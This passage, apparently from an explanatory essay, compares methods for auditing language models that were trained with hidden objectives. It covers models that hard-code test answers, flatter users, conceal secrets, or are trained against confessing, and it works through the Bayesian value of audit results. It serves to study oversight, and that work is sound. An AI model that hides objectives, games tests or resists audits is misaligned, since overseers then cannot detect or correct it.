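Across the four groups, these changes roughly cancel out. Most of the losses came from one tool, steering the models towards honesty, which reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The other four tools average about 3 points better than chat alone, still far behind the best outside tools.

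The comparison somewhat favours the outside tools, because much of their advantage came from an extra model that helped the agent use them. When the agent had to write its own inputs for them, they did no better than ordinary chat. The agent also failed to follow up good evidence from the internal tools. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. A person who knew programming might have made the connection, or a circuit diagram might have revealed it by showing how those features affected the answer. *AuditBench* includes no tools that trace circuits, so its results are little evidence about whether such a diagram would help.

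The SAE helped in some cases. On a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 15 with prefilling on varied inputs. For the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, but having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the simulated users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. Chatting was enough for the models that always flattered users, so an auditor worried about open flattery would have had little use for a circuit, at least for detecting it.

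*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison, found a similar ranking and helps explain it. The researchers trained models to use a secret without revealing it. The secret was a word that the model hinted at, an encoded instruction that it followed, or the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the instruction and the gender. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. No method worked well for the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

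The internal tools worked less well on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. They helped more on ordinary prompts, where the model used it. The same measurements on the original model mostly didn't help, so the tools were detecting something that training had added. Auditors should therefore look inside a model during the suspicious behavior, as Anthropic did with the omelette, and not only during its denials.

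Artificial secrets can make internal methods look better than they are. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models for two of the tasks without adding unrelated conversations. The activations became biased towards the secret, and the internal tools seemed unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Sheshadri and colleagues worry similarly about *AuditBench*, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a bad objective that emerged gradually might be spread more widely.

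There is also reason to expect the outside tools to get worse. They rely on a model revealing, in some unusual format, what it otherwise hides, and the open replication showed that further training can prevent this. Internal tools might then be the only ones left. But in *AuditBench*, the stronger training against confession made the internal tools less useful too, so auditors can't assume that what a model stops saying will remain easy to read from its activations.

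### From the game to real audits

The researchers who replicated Anthropic's game say its methods have influenced the company's audits of production models. In the best-documented example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using directions and SAE features, not circuits.

One obstacle to using circuits in the same way is the expense of training a transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate one for the model with the hidden goal, in addition to the one with 30 million features for the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a developer that already has a transcoder can make as many attribution graphs as it likes, and Google DeepMind says the graphs should then be a standard tool, despite its doubts about ambitious reverse-engineering. If the success rate of one in four carried over, an auditor with 20 suspicious answers could expect a satisfying explanation for about five. The rate might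 well be lower for long agentic runs.

### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a bad objective. A search for a mechanism behind it would raise an alarm for 30 per cent of models that have one and, mistakenly, for 5 per cent of models that don't. If the search raises an alarm, the probability of a bad objective becomes

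$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.40.$$

If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.076.$$

A positive result raises the probability that a model has a bad objective from 10 to 40 per cent, while a negative result lowers it only to 7.6 per cent. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a bad objective, and the search would miss 70 of them. Narrow findings are therefore much better evidence of a bad objective than of its absence.

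A detection rate of 30 per cent may be too high. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate, because every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour and the teams in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong with theirs. The agent also succeeded if just one of its ten guesses was right, whereas a developer would have to investigate all ten. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include models without a planted behaviour and count how often auditors report one anyway.

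The false-alarm rate matters a great deal. If it were 20 per cent instead of 5, an alarm would raise the probability only from 10 to about 14 per cent. Internal tools could produce false alarms. Honesty steering, for example, made models confess to faults that nobody had trained into them.

After an alarm, tracing a mechanism can be more useful than it was in the first search, because the auditor now has a specific claim to test. Suppose the auditor uses the suspected mechanism to predict how the model will behave in a new situation, and such a prediction comes true for 80 per cent of models that have the bad objective and 5 per cent of those that don't. Success would raise the probability that this model has the bad objective from 40 to 91 per cent, and failure would lower it to 12 per cent. This calculation assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Checking the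 same SAE feature on more prompts would therefore add much less than testing behaviour that nobody had looked at.

Clearing a model is harder. To lower the probability of a bad objective from 10 to 1 per cent, a single search that found nothing would need to be able to detect about 91 per cent of bad objectives. Eight searches with the original 30 per cent detection rate would also be enough if they all found nothing, but about a third of harmless models would set off at least one false alarm. The searches would also have to be independent, which eight searches for the same motive would not be.
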